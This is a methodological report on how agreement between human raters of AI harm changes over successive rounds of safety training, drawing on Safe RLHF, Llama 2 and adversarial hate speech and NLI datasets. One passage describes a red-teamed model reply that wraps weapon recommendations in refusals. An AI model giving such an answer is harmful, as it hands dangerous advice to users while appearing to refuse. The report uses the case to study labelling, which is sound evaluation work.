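Raters sometimes have a third option, such as "unsure" or a button that sends the output to a senior reviewer. Suppose that in the late round each rater calls a borderline output harmful 25% of the time, safe 25% of the time and unsure 50% of the time, and labels other outputs as before. The same answers give four different scores:

| Treatment of "unsure" | Raw agreement | Kappa |
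|---|---|---|
| Count it as harmful | 94.7% | 0.52 |
| Keep it as a third label | 93.7% | 0.44 |
| Drop the output if either rater is unsure | 95.6% | 0.35 |
| Count it as safe | 94.7% | 0.29 |

Raw agreement barely changes, but kappa ranges from 0.29 to 0.52. A developer who counted "unsure" as harmful in one round and as safe in the next could record a large fall in kappa even if the raters behaved the same way.

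If a report counts only the outputs on which all raters agree, its score can fall when raters are added, even if they are no worse. In the late round, two raters agree on 94% of outputs, three raters all agree on 91%, and five on 87%. Average agreement between pairs stays at 94%, so developers should use it when the size of the panel changes.

### Few harmful outputs, wide intervals

If the developer sent 500 random outputs to two raters in each round, the raters in the late round would both flag about 10, split on about 29 and both pass about 461. Kappa depends heavily on the 10 outputs both raters flag. The standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.20 to 0.56 for the late round, compared with 0.78 to 0.88 for the early round. An interval of plus or minus 0.05 would take about 6,500 outputs with two labels each in the late round, but only about 490 in the early round.

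The formula can also understate how much kappa varies in small samples. In Gwet's simulation with 20 items, kappa had a standard deviation of about 0.39 across samples, while the formula gave about 0.18. With 100 items the formula was nearly right. AC1 varied much less, but its narrow intervals do not make it a better measure of agreement about harm.

### What to publish each round

For the example, a report based on 500 random outputs with two labels each would look like this, with approximate 95% intervals in brackets:

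| Figure | Early round | Late round |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are "harmful" | 55% (51–59%) | 5% (3–6%) |
| Raw agreement | 91% (89–94%) | 94% (92–96%) |
| Agreement on "harmful" | 92% (90–95%) | 41% (24–58%) |
| Agreement on "safe" | 91% (88–93%) | 97% (96–98%) |
| Kappa | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.38 (0.20–0.56) |
| AC1 | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) |

The share of "harmful" labels is only an estimate of the base rate, the true share of harmful outputs, because some of those labels are mistaken. The report should also state how the developer chose the outputs, how many raters saw each one and how the developer counted "unsure" answers. For two raters, it should give the number of outputs that both flagged, only one flagged and neither flagged, so that readers can calculate whichever agreement score they prefer.

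Agreement scores depend on both the raters and the outputs they label. To separate the two effects, the developer also needs a fixed set of outputs that raters label again in every round, mixed in with new ones so that they don't stand out. Because these outputs stay the same, a fall in kappa larger than its uncertainty interval would point to a change in the raters or the rules. The set can include extra harmful and borderline outputs, as long as nobody treats its kappa as a measure of agreement on the current model's outputs. Over time the set will resemble the model's new outputs less, so it cannot replace a fresh random sample.

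Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement score. He chose the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. He also proposes a minimum alpha of 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. The raters in the two-round example would meet both thresholds in the early round and neither in the late one.

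## What do records of multi-round language model training show?

Peking University's Safe RLHF and Meta's Llama 2 are two of the better-documented cases of multi-round training, but neither group published rater agreement on harm labels for each round. The Peking University researchers published the accuracy of each round's cost model, and Meta plotted how strongly raters preferred one response to another in each weekly batch. Both measures moved as they would if raters disagreed more, but several other things changed at the same time.

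### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

When Dai and colleagues scored Alpaca-7B's answers to their evaluation prompts, about half had a cost above zero and half below. The first round of training lowered the cost of the answers, the second reduced the number above zero, and the third mostly raised helpfulness. They explain that the model was safe enough by the third round for the method to focus on keeping harm at the same level.

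The share of answers that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell similarly, from 53.08% to 2.45% by Beaver-v3. When people compared the models' answers directly, Beaver-v3 scored about 238 Elo points higher on harmlessness than Alpaca-7B. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning roughly 80% of comparisons.

The evaluation prompts included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming exercise, but the red-teamers had written those to break Beaver-v1 and Beaver-v2, so new attacks on Beaver-v3 would probably succeed more than 2.45% of the time.

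The table gives the share of held-out labels or rankings that each round's models predicted correctly. The last column is for "unified" models, which the researchers trained and tested on a balanced mix of data from all three rounds.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that wrote the responses | Alpaca-7B | Beaver-v1 | Beaver-v2 | All three |
| Cost model, harm labels | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |
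| Cost model, harm rankings | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Reward model, helpfulness rankings | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |

The cost model's accuracy on harm labels fell by 11 points between the first and second rounds, then rose slightly. Its accuracy on harm rankings hardly changed. The labels may have become noisier, since a cost model can't predict a label that depends on which rater gave it.

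### How much noise would explain the fall?

Errors in the test labels limit the accuracy that any model can show. Suppose 10% of the test labels are wrong, at random, and the cost model is right about 93% of responses. It matches the label when both are right, which happens 83.7% of the time, and when both are wrong, which happens 0.7% of the time. Its measured accuracy is 84.4%, almost the same as in the second round of Safe RLHF. In general, with true accuracy $t$ and flip rate $f$, the measured accuracy is

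$$a = t(1-f) + (1-t)f$$

With a flip rate of $f$, a perfect model would score $1-f$, or 90% if $f$ is 10%. The first-round score of 95.62% implies a flip rate of at most 4.4%. If the second cost model was really as accurate as the first and its score fell only because of noise, the second-round flip rate must have been between 12% and 15.5%.

That would be a large jump, and it is hard to reconcile with the 90% rule for accepting batches. At a flip rate of 10%, the second cost model's true accuracy would be about 93.2%, at least 2.4 points below the first one's. So noise within the limit set by the 90% rule could explain most of the fall, but not all of it.

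The formula assumes that flips are random. If raters consistently mislabel one kind of response, the cost model learns the same mistake from the training labels, and the mistake counts as correct against the test labels. These errors can grow from round to round without lowering measured accuracy.

A model's accuracy also sets a minimum for rater agreement. The most accurate way to predict one rater's labels is to always choose the majority view, so if a model's accuracy is $a$, two independent raters would agree at least $1 - 2a(1-a)$ of the time. For harm labels, this minimum is 91.6% in the first round, 73.9% in the second and 75.7% in the third. Accuracy doesn't set a maximum, because a weak model can score badly on labels that every rater agrees about. Agreement could therefore have fallen by a quarter after the first round, or it could have risen.

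The lower bound on first-round agreement is higher than the 81.68% agreement that Ji and colleagues measured in BeaverTails. The Safe RLHF test responses may have been easier to judge, or corrections by the quality team and the researchers may have already removed many disputes from the data.

### What else changed after the first round?

Each cost model was tested on data from its own round, so the fall in accuracy comes from comparing three models on three different tests. In the two-round example, a model that always chose the majority label would score 93% in the early round and 96% in the late one, because most late outputs are plainly safe. Dai and colleagues chose the prompts, which included red-team prompts from the second round on. If they had instead tested on random samples of each policy's outputs, the reasoning in the example would predict rising accuracy.

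Red-team prompts can produce responses that are hard for a model to label but not for people. When a red-teamer asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder weapon, its answer began and ended with a refusal but recommended a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun in between. Most raters would presumably call that harmful, but a cost model that has learned to treat "I cannot answer this question" as a sign of safety could easily label it safe.

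The researchers also changed the training loss. The first cost model had no regularization, while the second and third added a penalty of $0.01\,C^2$ on each score, which discourages extreme values. If the loss had only a classification term, a response that 98% of raters call harmful would score about $+3.9$ without the penalty and about $+2.6$ with it. Both scores are above zero, so the penalty alone should not reverse many predicted labels, though it can affect what a neural network learns in less obvious ways.

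The timing doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Accuracy dropped once, when the red-team prompts, the penalty and the first safety-trained policy were all introduced at the same time, and it did not drop again in the third round. If disputes increased steadily as the policy became safer, one would expect another drop.

The unified cost model's result is slightly more suggestive. It ranked harm correctly 70.44% of the time, less often than any of the three separate models. Raters may have judged harm by different standards in different rounds, which would make it hard for one model to fit all the labels. But the unified model may also have done worse because its prompts and responses were more varied.

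### The 66.53% agreement figure and the 90% rule

Dai and colleagues report only one agreement figure for safety, 66.53%, which can't show a trend because it comes from an experiment on first-round responses. The figure probably describes harm rankings rather than harm labels. The researchers compare it with agreement on an overall preference, which is also a choice between responses, and BeaverTails raters agreed on only 60.91% of harm rankings. Also, if raters had agreed on 66.53% of harm labels, no model could have matched more than about 79% of one rater's labels, yet the first cost model matched 95.62%.

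If 66.53% is agreement on rankings, applying the same floor formula to the ranking accuracies gives agreement of at least 63.6% in the second round and 61.7% in the third, so agreement on rankings can have fallen by at most about five points. That is a much smaller drop than in the two-round example, where rankings come close to chance. This is probably because the researchers kept choosing prompts that still produced harmful answers, so raters still had differences in harm to compare. They also let crowdworkers mark pairs as invalid, which may have removed some of the hardest comparisons.

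The 66.53% figure also shows that the 90% rule is a poor measure of agreement between raters. If two raters each match the researchers on 90% of the same items, they must match each other on at least 80%. The Safe RLHF raters fell well short of that on safety. Perhaps the researchers averaged the rankings with easier judgements, or perhaps they approved any answer that was defensible, which would fit their term "approval rate". In either case, a batch could pass even if its raters often disagreed, and agreement could fall from round to round without any batch failing. Dai and colleagues do not report how many batches were rejected in each round, which would help.

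### Fourteen batches of Llama 2 comparisons

Meta's *Llama 2* describes 14 weekly batches containing 1,418,091 comparisons, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, chose the better of two responses and said how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure". Over the batches, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell.

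Meta attributes the change to better models, which made it harder for raters to choose between two good answers. This matches the prediction that responses become harder to rank as they improve. A near-tie means only that one rater was unsure, not that raters disagreed, but Meta also found that raters agreed less on similar responses. The same pattern appeared when Meta evaluated the helpfulness of finished models. Inter-rater reliability on a seven-point scale ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, and it was lower when the two models won about equally often, as with Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT.

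The batch record can't show whether harm rankings became harder, because it combines helpfulness and safety comparisons and seems to be mostly helpfulness. In an experiment on the effect of safety data, Meta used about 0.9 million helpfulness samples and at most 0.1 million safety samples. If a tenth of the comparisons were about safety, near-ties could rise from 10% to 30% overall even if they stayed at 10% for safety and rose only for helpfulness, to about 32%.

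The raters' task also changed as the average dialogue grew from 547 to 1,008 tokens (words or pieces of words) and Meta asked raters to move from simple prompts to more complex ones. New raters joined over the months, and Meta revised its safety guidelines as it found new risks. The two responses in each pair came from different model variants, so raters' preferences depended partly on which variants Meta chose to compare.

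Meta's safety data shows how much a reward model's accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. In 18% of pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other was not. Both responses were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%, so for most pairs the safety labels did not settle the ranking. Meta's safety reward model ranked 94.3% of the mixed pairs correctly, but fewer than 60% of the pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. If later batches contained 10% mixed pairs, 70% safe pairs and 20% unsafe pairs, overall accuracy would fall from about 65% to 61% even if accuracy on each kind of pair stayed the same. Meta also left out pairs in which the rater preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, on the grounds that safer responses should be better. Those pairs may have included real disagreements as well as mistakes.

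The later batches were still useful for training, since Meta found that its reward models kept improving as it added data. For Llama 3, however, Meta discarded near-ties.

### Agreement on Llama 2's safety ratings

Meta measured agreement on safety directly when it evaluated finished models. Three raters scored each response to about 2,000 adversarial prompts on a five-point scale, where a score of 1 or 2 meant a safety violation, and a majority vote determined whether the response counted as a violation. Inter-rater reliability ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches of annotations and averaged 0.92 for Llama 2-Chat. It was lower for models that often gave unsafe responses, such as Vicuna, an openly available chat model.

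Meta's results may not be good evidence that agreement improves as models become safer, because Meta measured agreement with Gwet's AC1 and AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scales. AC1 can rise even when the raters don't change. In the two-round example, it rose from 0.83 to 0.94 with identical raters.

Meta's agreement score of 0.92 is compatible with raters who seldom flag the same responses. Meta found violations in about 4.45% of the responses from Llama 2-Chat 34B, and two raters who each flagged 4.45% of responses at random would have an AC1 of 0.91. The comparison is not exact, because Meta's 0.92 is an AC2 score, probably calculated from all five points of the scale.

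The majority vote also hides some disputes. If only one of three raters saw a violation, the response counted as safe, so a violation rate of 4.45% does not show how many other responses a single rater flagged.

### Later pipelines and re-analyses

No round-by-round agreement figures have been found for the released Safe RLHF data or for a later cost-model pipeline, though an obscure or unpublished breakdown may exist. The later work shows several ways disagreement can be lost from the record.

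For *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a small team labelled responses as safe or unsafe. Annotators worked independently on overlapping subsets, compared their labels and discussed the differences until they agreed. This should make the final labels more consistent, but those labels don't show how often the annotators initially disagreed. *Safe RLHF-V* uses a seven-point safety scale and cites earlier findings that GPT-4o matches human annotators' accuracy and consistency. If one AI model does the labelling, asking it twice tests only whether it repeats its answer.

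In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, the Peking University group (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) released an enlarged dataset with 265,000 question-and-answer pairs, 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 of the dataset's response pairs. The model judged 82.2% of the "chosen" responses unsafe, and found a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one in only 16% of the pairs.

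"Chosen" means the safer of two responses, and both can be harmful, so that result is mostly not label noise. The dataset has separate harm labels for this reason. The 82.2% also depends on one AI judge, which may be stricter than the original raters.

*CourtGuard* (2026) comes closer to measuring disputes. Its researchers relabelled items from PKU-SafeRLHF under a different safety policy and found that the labels changed mainly for borderline responses, which gave neutral, factual information that someone could still use to cause harm. They concluded that the changes were not random noise, since the original labels depended on whether a response neutralised the risk and the new ones on whether it enabled harm. This supports the idea that borderline outputs produce disputed labels, but the study compares two policies on one dataset and does not separate the rounds of training.

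Some projects may already have the records needed for a better answer. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, contains 86,736 annotations from 12 people, with at least three per item. The team worked through the data in 11 chunks and audited 10–15% of each, so it could have compared agreement across chunks, but the paper reports a single figure of about 74%. The chunks were parts of one dataset, not outputs from successively safer models, so even a breakdown by chunk would mainly show how the annotators changed over time.

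## What happened where agreement was measured round by round?

Agreement scores for successive rounds exist for a related kind of work, in which people write texts to fool a classifier and researchers retrain it after each round. Agreement fell sharply in one hate speech project, fell slightly in a project on logical inference, and stayed high in two other hate speech projects.

### How this differs from labelling a policy's outputs

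Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, contrast two kinds of attack. In one, a person writes an offensive message that a classifier mistakes for a harmless one. In the other, which they used, a person tries to get an offensive reply out of a chatbot by talking to it. Red-teaming a policy is the second kind of attack, but the projects that published agreement by round used the first.

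A person attacking a classifier chooses a label and writes a text to fit it, and other annotators then check the label. Raters have to judge a policy's response from scratch because it has no intended label. The classifier corresponds to the cost model, not the policy, because each round collects texts that the classifier gets wrong, including harmless texts that it labels hateful. The writers produce roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, so a chance-corrected agreement score can't fall sharply just because harm has become rare.

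Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues collected 41,255 English entries over four rounds in *Learning from the Worst* (2020). Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues continued that series in *Hatemoji* (2021) with three more rounds on hate expressed with emoji. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider built GAHD, a German dataset of 10,996 examples, over four rounds in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024). Nie, Williams and colleagues ran three rounds in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) on natural language inference, in which people read a passage and judge whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

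| Project | Score | Agreement, round by round | What writers had to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha | none given, 0.815, 0.55, 0.52 | Scripted tricks in round two, then texts modelled on real hateful content |
| Kirk and colleagues | Randolph's kappa | 0.903, 0.902, 0.913 | Clearly hateful or clearly harmless texts |
| Goldzycher and colleagues | Cohen's kappa | 0.83, 0.99, none given, 0.89 | Texts outside the grey area |
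| Nie and colleagues | Fleiss' kappa | 0.721, 0.691, 0.679 | Statements that fit an assigned label |

Randolph's kappa assumes that someone guessing at random would use every label equally often, so with two labels the agreement it expects by chance is always 50%. These datasets are balanced enough that the hate speech scores can be roughly compared.

### The fall between rounds two and three

Vidgen and colleagues started with a classifier trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. In the first round, one other annotator checked each entry, and about 9% were marked incorrect. The researchers gave no agreement score for that round. From the second round on, half the entries were originals and half were minimal edits that flipped the label, such as replacing a minority group with "the local council". Three to five other annotators checked each original that had fooled the classifier.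 The alpha scores cover the originals, so they probably describe agreement on the classifier's mistakes more than on all the entries.

If the two labels were evenly split, an alpha of 0.815 means that two annotators disagreed about 9% of the time, an alpha of 0.55 means about 22%, and round four's 0.52 means 24%. The paper calls 0.52 similar to round two, evidently a slip for round three. Agreement therefore dropped once and then levelled off, as the accuracy of the cost model in Safe RLHF did. The share of entries that fooled the classifier followed a similar course, falling from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three.

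The researchers link the lower agreement to a rise in "animosity", their term for implicit or subtle abuse. Animosity made up 15% of the hateful entries in round two, 24% in round three and 29% in round four, and it tends to produce more disagreement than open abuse. This is close to the mechanism proposed for safety training. As the classifier learns to catch blatant hate, writers move on to subtler hate, and annotators disagree about it.

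Animosity appears to explain at most about half of the fall in agreement. Based on the number of animosity entries and the rate at which they fooled the classifier, they made up about 9% of all successful attacks in round two and 23% in both later rounds. Even if annotators split evenly on every animosity entry and never on anything else, those 14 extra points would add only about 7 points of disagreement, and the actual rise was about 13. The estimate is rough because the published error rates mix originals with edited entries, and the other kinds of hate may also have become subtler.

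Other things changed at the same time. In round two, the researchers gave writers a list of tricks for fooling the classifier, such as misspelling a slur or repeating letters in a word. People easily recognize many of these. Before round three, the researchers banned template sentences in which only the name of the group changed, which must also have been easy to check, and asked writers to take inspiration from real hateful content online. They also revised the guidelines after every round. The group of annotators changed too, since ten of the 20 worked only in the last four weeks of the project.

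Agreement may therefore have been unusually high in round two, when writers worked from a script, and then fallen to an ordinary level once they imitated real content. Vidgen and colleagues point out that 0.55 is comparable with agreement on other hate speech datasets, one of which reached 0.45.

The alpha score also reflects disagreement about things other than whether an entry is hateful. Annotators could flag an entry if they thought it was unrealistic, or if they agreed it was hateful but disagreed about the type or target, and the researchers counted every flag as a vote that the entry was incorrect. A greater variety of hate gives annotators more types to disagree about. The number of entries sent to an expert, including edited ones, rose by less than a third, from 760 in round two to 981 in round three.

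### More subtle hate without more disagreement

Kirk and colleagues provide the best test of whether subtlety alone lowers agreement. They used similar categories of hate and the same kind of loop, starting with a classifier trained on the four earlier rounds. Ten annotators wrote the entries, two others checked each one, and an expert settled disagreements.

As the classifier learned to recognise simple substitutions of emoji for words, the annotators turned to irony, satire and mockery. Animosity rose from 7% of the hateful entries to 22% and then 28%, almost the same share as in the final round of the earlier project, while threats and dehumanizing language declined. Yet agreement on the original entries did not fall. Two annotators disagreed 4% to 5% of the time in every round, compared with 24% in the earlier project's final round.

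Some of this difference may come from the way the earlier project counted flags, but probably not all of it. Kirk and colleagues also gave annotators different instructions, telling them that each entry had to be clearly hateful or clearly not. A mocking remark can be hard for a classifier because seeing the insult requires a logical step, but still be obvious to a person who takes that step.

The expert also reviewed a smaller share of the original entries each round, 27% in the first of these rounds, then 19% and 17%. Most of those reviews can't have been about the basic label, because a kappa of 0.90 with three annotators per entry means that the annotators disagreed on the label for only about 7% of entries.

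Annotators on this project also received updated guidance at a daily meeting, so changing guidance doesn't by itself make agreement fall. The team was small, worked together for three weeks and had experience of hate speech projects. These conditions favour high agreement and are hard to maintain in a large labelling operation.

### GAHD and the 40 rejected flags

Goldzycher and colleagues told their annotators to write clear-cut examples rather than exploit grey areas in the definition. They changed the method in every round, so differences in their scores between rounds do not reflect improvements in the classifier alone.

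In round one, annotators wrote entries freely. A second annotator disagreed with 208 of roughly 2,200 entries, or about 9%, which gave a kappa of 0.83. In round two, annotators mostly checked 3,996 German translations of entries from the English project. That round's kappa of 0.99 covers only the 138 new examples they also wrote, not the translations. On a set of that size and balance, it corresponds to a single disagreement, so the true disagreement rate could easily have been 3% or 4%.

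In round four, the researchers gave annotators examples that the classifier had labelled wrongly or with little confidence and asked them to edit each one so that its label flipped. An expert checked the 1,253 results, with a kappa of 0.89. Annotators objected to the original example's label 132 times, about 9% of the cases they did not skip. They therefore left most labels undisputed on examples that were hard for the classifier, although the same small group had written and checked many of those examples.

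The researchers offer two explanations for the changing scores. Annotators with similar views may have done more of the work in some rounds, and annotators may have learned to write examples that fitted the definitions more clearly. If the second is right, practice raised agreement while the classifier was getting stronger, contrary to the safety-training argument.

Round three is more like a late round of safety training, because nobody wrote the texts for the project. The researchers ran the classifier on one million sentences from German newspapers. It labelled 8,056 as hate speech, and annotators checked 3,227 of them, starting with the classifier's most confident predictions. They marked only 87, or 2.7%, as hateful. An expert then reviewed those 87 and rejected 40.

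That is a rejection rate of 46%, on a set in which harm was about as rare as in Beaver-v3's evaluation answers. The late round in the two-round example was similar, with the second rater rejecting 59% of flags. Here, though, all 40 disagreements came from one annotator, who mostly counted hate against groups that the project did not protect, or reports of hate speech that the newspaper did not endorse, so borderline sentences were not the main cause. When true cases are this rare, one person who applies a rule differently can account for almost half the flags. The expert did not review the sentences that annotators had marked as harmless, so the number of hateful ones they missed is unknown, and the round has no agreement score.

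### Fewer confirmed failures in Adversarial NLI

Agreement in Nie and colleagues' data fell slightly, from 0.721 to 0.679, but not consistently. Each round had a development set and a test set, and between the first two rounds agreement rose in one set and fell in the other. The share of checkers' labels that matched the writer's also declined slowly, from 86.1% to 84.6% and then 83.9%.

These figures leave out the examples people disagreed on most. For every statement that fooled the model, two other people checked the writer's label, and a third broke ties. The researchers calculated kappa on the development and test sets, which included only examples where at least two checkers had confirmed the writer's label. They moved examples to the training data if the checkers overruled the writer, and discarded them if nobody agreed.

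A different pair of numbers in the same paper comes closer to the question about flagged outputs. For each round, Nie and colleagues report how often the model disagreed with the writer, and how often checkers confirmed that the model was wrong:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed model errors | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
| Confirmed model errors | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
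| Share of claims confirmed | 62% | 49% | 49% | 47% |

The last row follows from the other two. As the model improved, checkers confirmed a smaller share of the claimed errors, even though the agreement scores hardly moved. Between the first two rounds, confirmed errors fell by more than half, while unconfirmed ones fell by only about a quarter, from about 11 to 8.5 per 100 examples. In the two-round example, mistaken flags grew as a share of all flags in the same way.

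The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages and the third added news, fiction and other genres, so the Wikipedia column is the fairest comparison. After the first round, the researchers also raised the number of attempts writers had per passage from five to ten. This could have brought in more weak claims, since a writer who has failed several times may settle for a doubtful example.

These figures don't separate unconfirmed claims that are wrong from those on which reasonable people differ. Other evidence suggests that genuine disputes were common. *NOPE* (2021), which introduces a dataset about the unstated assumptions in sentences, compares agreement across several inference datasets. In Adversarial NLI, 13.0% of examples had no majority label, against 2.0% and 1.8% in two ordinary datasets, SNLI and MNLI. All annotators agreed on 41.6% of the Adversarial NLI examples, compared with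 about 58% in the other two. The comparison is rough because the datasets did not all collect the same number of labels per example, but the gap is large. Examples chosen to fool a model can therefore attract more disagreement than ordinary examples, though this doesn't show that disagreement keeps growing with each round.

### Rounds without comparable scores

Neither of two often-cited earlier projects on chatbot safety shows how agreement changed from round to round. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds in which crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would label safe. The workers' average score, out of five, fell from 4.56 to 2.56 and then 1.6 as the classifier improved. In the last round, 1.2% of messages contained profanity, compared with 18.2% of messages that workers wrote with no classifier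 to beat.

The offensive messages therefore became less blatant, as in the hate speech projects, but the label "offensive" came from the person who wrote the message. The safe examples came from ordinary conversations, and two other workers reviewed each one. So the dataset consists of messages written to offend and friendly small talk, with little in between for raters to dispute. When the researchers let workers attack within a conversation instead of with a single message, the average score rose again to 2.89. A remark such as "Yes, you should definitely do it!" can be harmless or terrible depending on the question before it.

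Xu and colleagues come closer to labelling a policy's outputs. Crowdworkers tried to provoke chatbots in 5,784 conversations and marked each reply as safe or unsafe. For an unsafe reply, the worker also guessed what share of the population would consider it unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or more than half. This is nearly a direct question about whether an output is borderline. Three other annotators then verified the labels.

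The workers talked to a set of existing chatbots, not to successive versions of one chatbot under safety training, so the guesses can't be used to tell whether borderline replies became more common. The researchers also admitted examples to the test set only when several annotators agreed, which excluded the disputed replies that would be most useful for this question. They acknowledge that this rule could leave out replies that offend mainly members of a minority group.

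### What separates the falling and stable cases?

The classifier improved in all the hate speech projects, so improvement alone doesn't explain why agreement fell in one of them. Subtlety doesn't explain it either, since animosity reached almost the same share in the emoji rounds and agreement didn't fall there. All three projects also changed their instructions as they went, so revised guidance doesn't explain the difference.

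The best remaining explanation for the difference in agreement is the kind of example the researchers asked writers to produce. Agreement stayed high where writers had to produce clear cases, and fell where they adapted real content and, in the last round, looked for the most nuanced examples they could find. The emoji rounds come closest to a controlled comparison, since they shared a method and several researchers with the project in which agreement fell. The explanation is plausible but not established, because there are only three projects and one of them also stopped using scripted tricks and brought in new annotators.

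This matters for cost models because a developer can't simply tell a policy to avoid the grey area, as the writers were told to. Red-teamers can aim for clear requests, but the policy may still give a partly harmful answer that someone has to label. High agreement among writers who avoid the grey area is therefore weak evidence of agreement on a policy's outputs. The newspaper sentences and the texts based on real content are better guides, though neither included a model's long, partly cautious answers.

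The size of the fall from 0.815 to 0.55 doesn't apply to Safe RLHF either. Those entries were mostly short statements about social groups, selected because they fooled a classifier, while Safe RLHF collects responses from the policy without selecting them for fooling the cost model. The cost model also learns from harm rankings, which none of these projects collected.

The falling share of confirmed errors in Adversarial NLI is more likely to carry over because it depends mainly on real failures becoming rarer, not on who wrote the text or what counts as harm.

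## Are raters making mistakes, reading unclear rules, or holding different values?

In the German hate speech project, all 40 flags that the expert rejected came from one annotator, who read the rules differently from the rest. Tired annotators clicking the wrong button, or sentences that nobody knew how to classify, could have produced the same rejection rate. An agreement score measures how often raters differ, but not why. Developers need to know the reason because more raters can outvote a careless one but can't settle what a vague rule means.

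Suppose a user asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and the model lists them with a warning. One rater marks the answer harmful and another marks it safe. One of them may have made a mistake, by missing the warning or not knowing enough chemistry to judge the list. The item or the rules may be unclear, for example if the guidelines don't say whether a warning is enough. Or both raters may understand the answer and the rules but hold different values, because one thinks a model should withhold such lists and the other thinks people need them.

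### Telling the sources apart

A developer can ask the same person to label the output again, ask experts to label it under the same rules, or look at the rater's other labels for a pattern.

| Source | Same person labels again | Experts label it | Rater's other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Label often changes | They agree with each other | No pattern |
| Lack of expertise | Label usually stays | They agree with each other | Mistakes cluster on technical topics |
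| Unclear item or rule | Changes if the rater was unsure, stays if the rater settled on one reading | They split too | Steady lean wherever the rule is vague |
| Difference of view | Label stays | They split too | Steady lean that survives a clearer rule |

Re-rating gives the most exact test. Two raters disagree about an output with probability $2p(1-p)$. Now give each rater a personal probability $\pi$ of flagging that output on any one occasion, so that $p$ is the average of $\pi$ over the pool. A rater who labels the output twice, without remembering the first label, contradicts themselves with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$. Averaged over the pool, this is

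$$2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi(1-\pi)] = 2p(1-p) - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(\pi)$$

The rate at which two raters disagree minus the rate at which one rater contradicts themselves is therefore twice the variance of $\pi$, which measures lasting differences between raters. If every rater is equally likely to flag the output or not, both rates are 50% and the gap is zero. If half the raters always flag it and half never do, nobody contradicts themselves and the gap is 50 points. If two raters disagree on 22% of outputs and one rater contradicts themselves on 14%, lasting differences account for 8 of the 22 points.

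A lasting disagreement may not reflect different values, however, because a rater who always misreads a rule, or who knows no chemistry, is also consistent. Two annotators can also pass every consistency check while interpreting the same word differently. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that much human feedback does not record real preferences, gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive.

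### Labelling without a definition of harm

Anthropic's early red-teaming work shows how much raters agree without a definition. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers tried to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation and rated their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 sampled attacks on the same scale. Half of these attacks were on a 52-billion-parameter model that had only been prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and half were on a version trained with RLHF.

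Among all four raters, including the attacker, Fleiss' kappa was 0.32. Under this measure, a 3 against a 4 counts as much disagreement as a 0 against a 4. Kappa rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted 3 and 4 as success and lower ratings as failure, so part of the disagreement was about degree. Leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. Attackers know what they were trying to get and may judge their own work differently from someone who reads only the transcript. If reviewers counted about 35% of attacks as successes, the share that attackers reported across the whole project, a kappa of 0.55 means that two reviewers disagreed about one attack in five.

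The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined because they considered it complex and subjective. They also doubted whether crowdworkers without knowledge of weapons could judge some replies, such as instructions for building a bomb. The rules were vague and expertise was missing, but the scores can't show how much each contributed to the disagreement because no reviewer rated the same attack twice.

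The experiment nearly compares an early round with a late one, since reviewers judged a barely protected model and a safety-trained one on the same task. But Ganguli and colleagues report agreement only for the two models combined. Interpreting separate kappas would also require each model's attack success rate, since kappa depends on how often a model fails.

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited the dataset that Anthropic released from this work. They examined about 4,200 responses that crowdworkers had chosen as the more harmless of a pair, and judged 43.7% of them harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing nonsense or repeating the question, and 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations. The researchers explain the harmful group as cases where both responses were harmful and the crowdworker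 followed the instructions correctly by picking the less harmful one.

The crowdworkers' prompts are better evidence that the instructions were unclear. Given the same request to elicit harm, some asked about violent crime and others about farts or alphabet soup. Chehbouni and colleagues attribute this range to the lack of a definition of harm. People with such different ideas of harm will label responses differently even if no one makes a mistake.

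Written comments can show which idea a rater had in mind. In *Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues), a study of AI-generated images, 637 annotators rated 1,000 pairs of prompts and images and left 5,372 comments. Some worried that red paint looked like blood, which is a problem with the item. Others complained about distorted faces, so they were partly judging image quality, and one objected on moral grounds to a sexualised picture of a secretary. The study found that the guidelines affected both which images annotators flagged and the reasons they gave. The comments are incomplete, since a third of the annotators wrote none, and long text responses may cause different problems from images.

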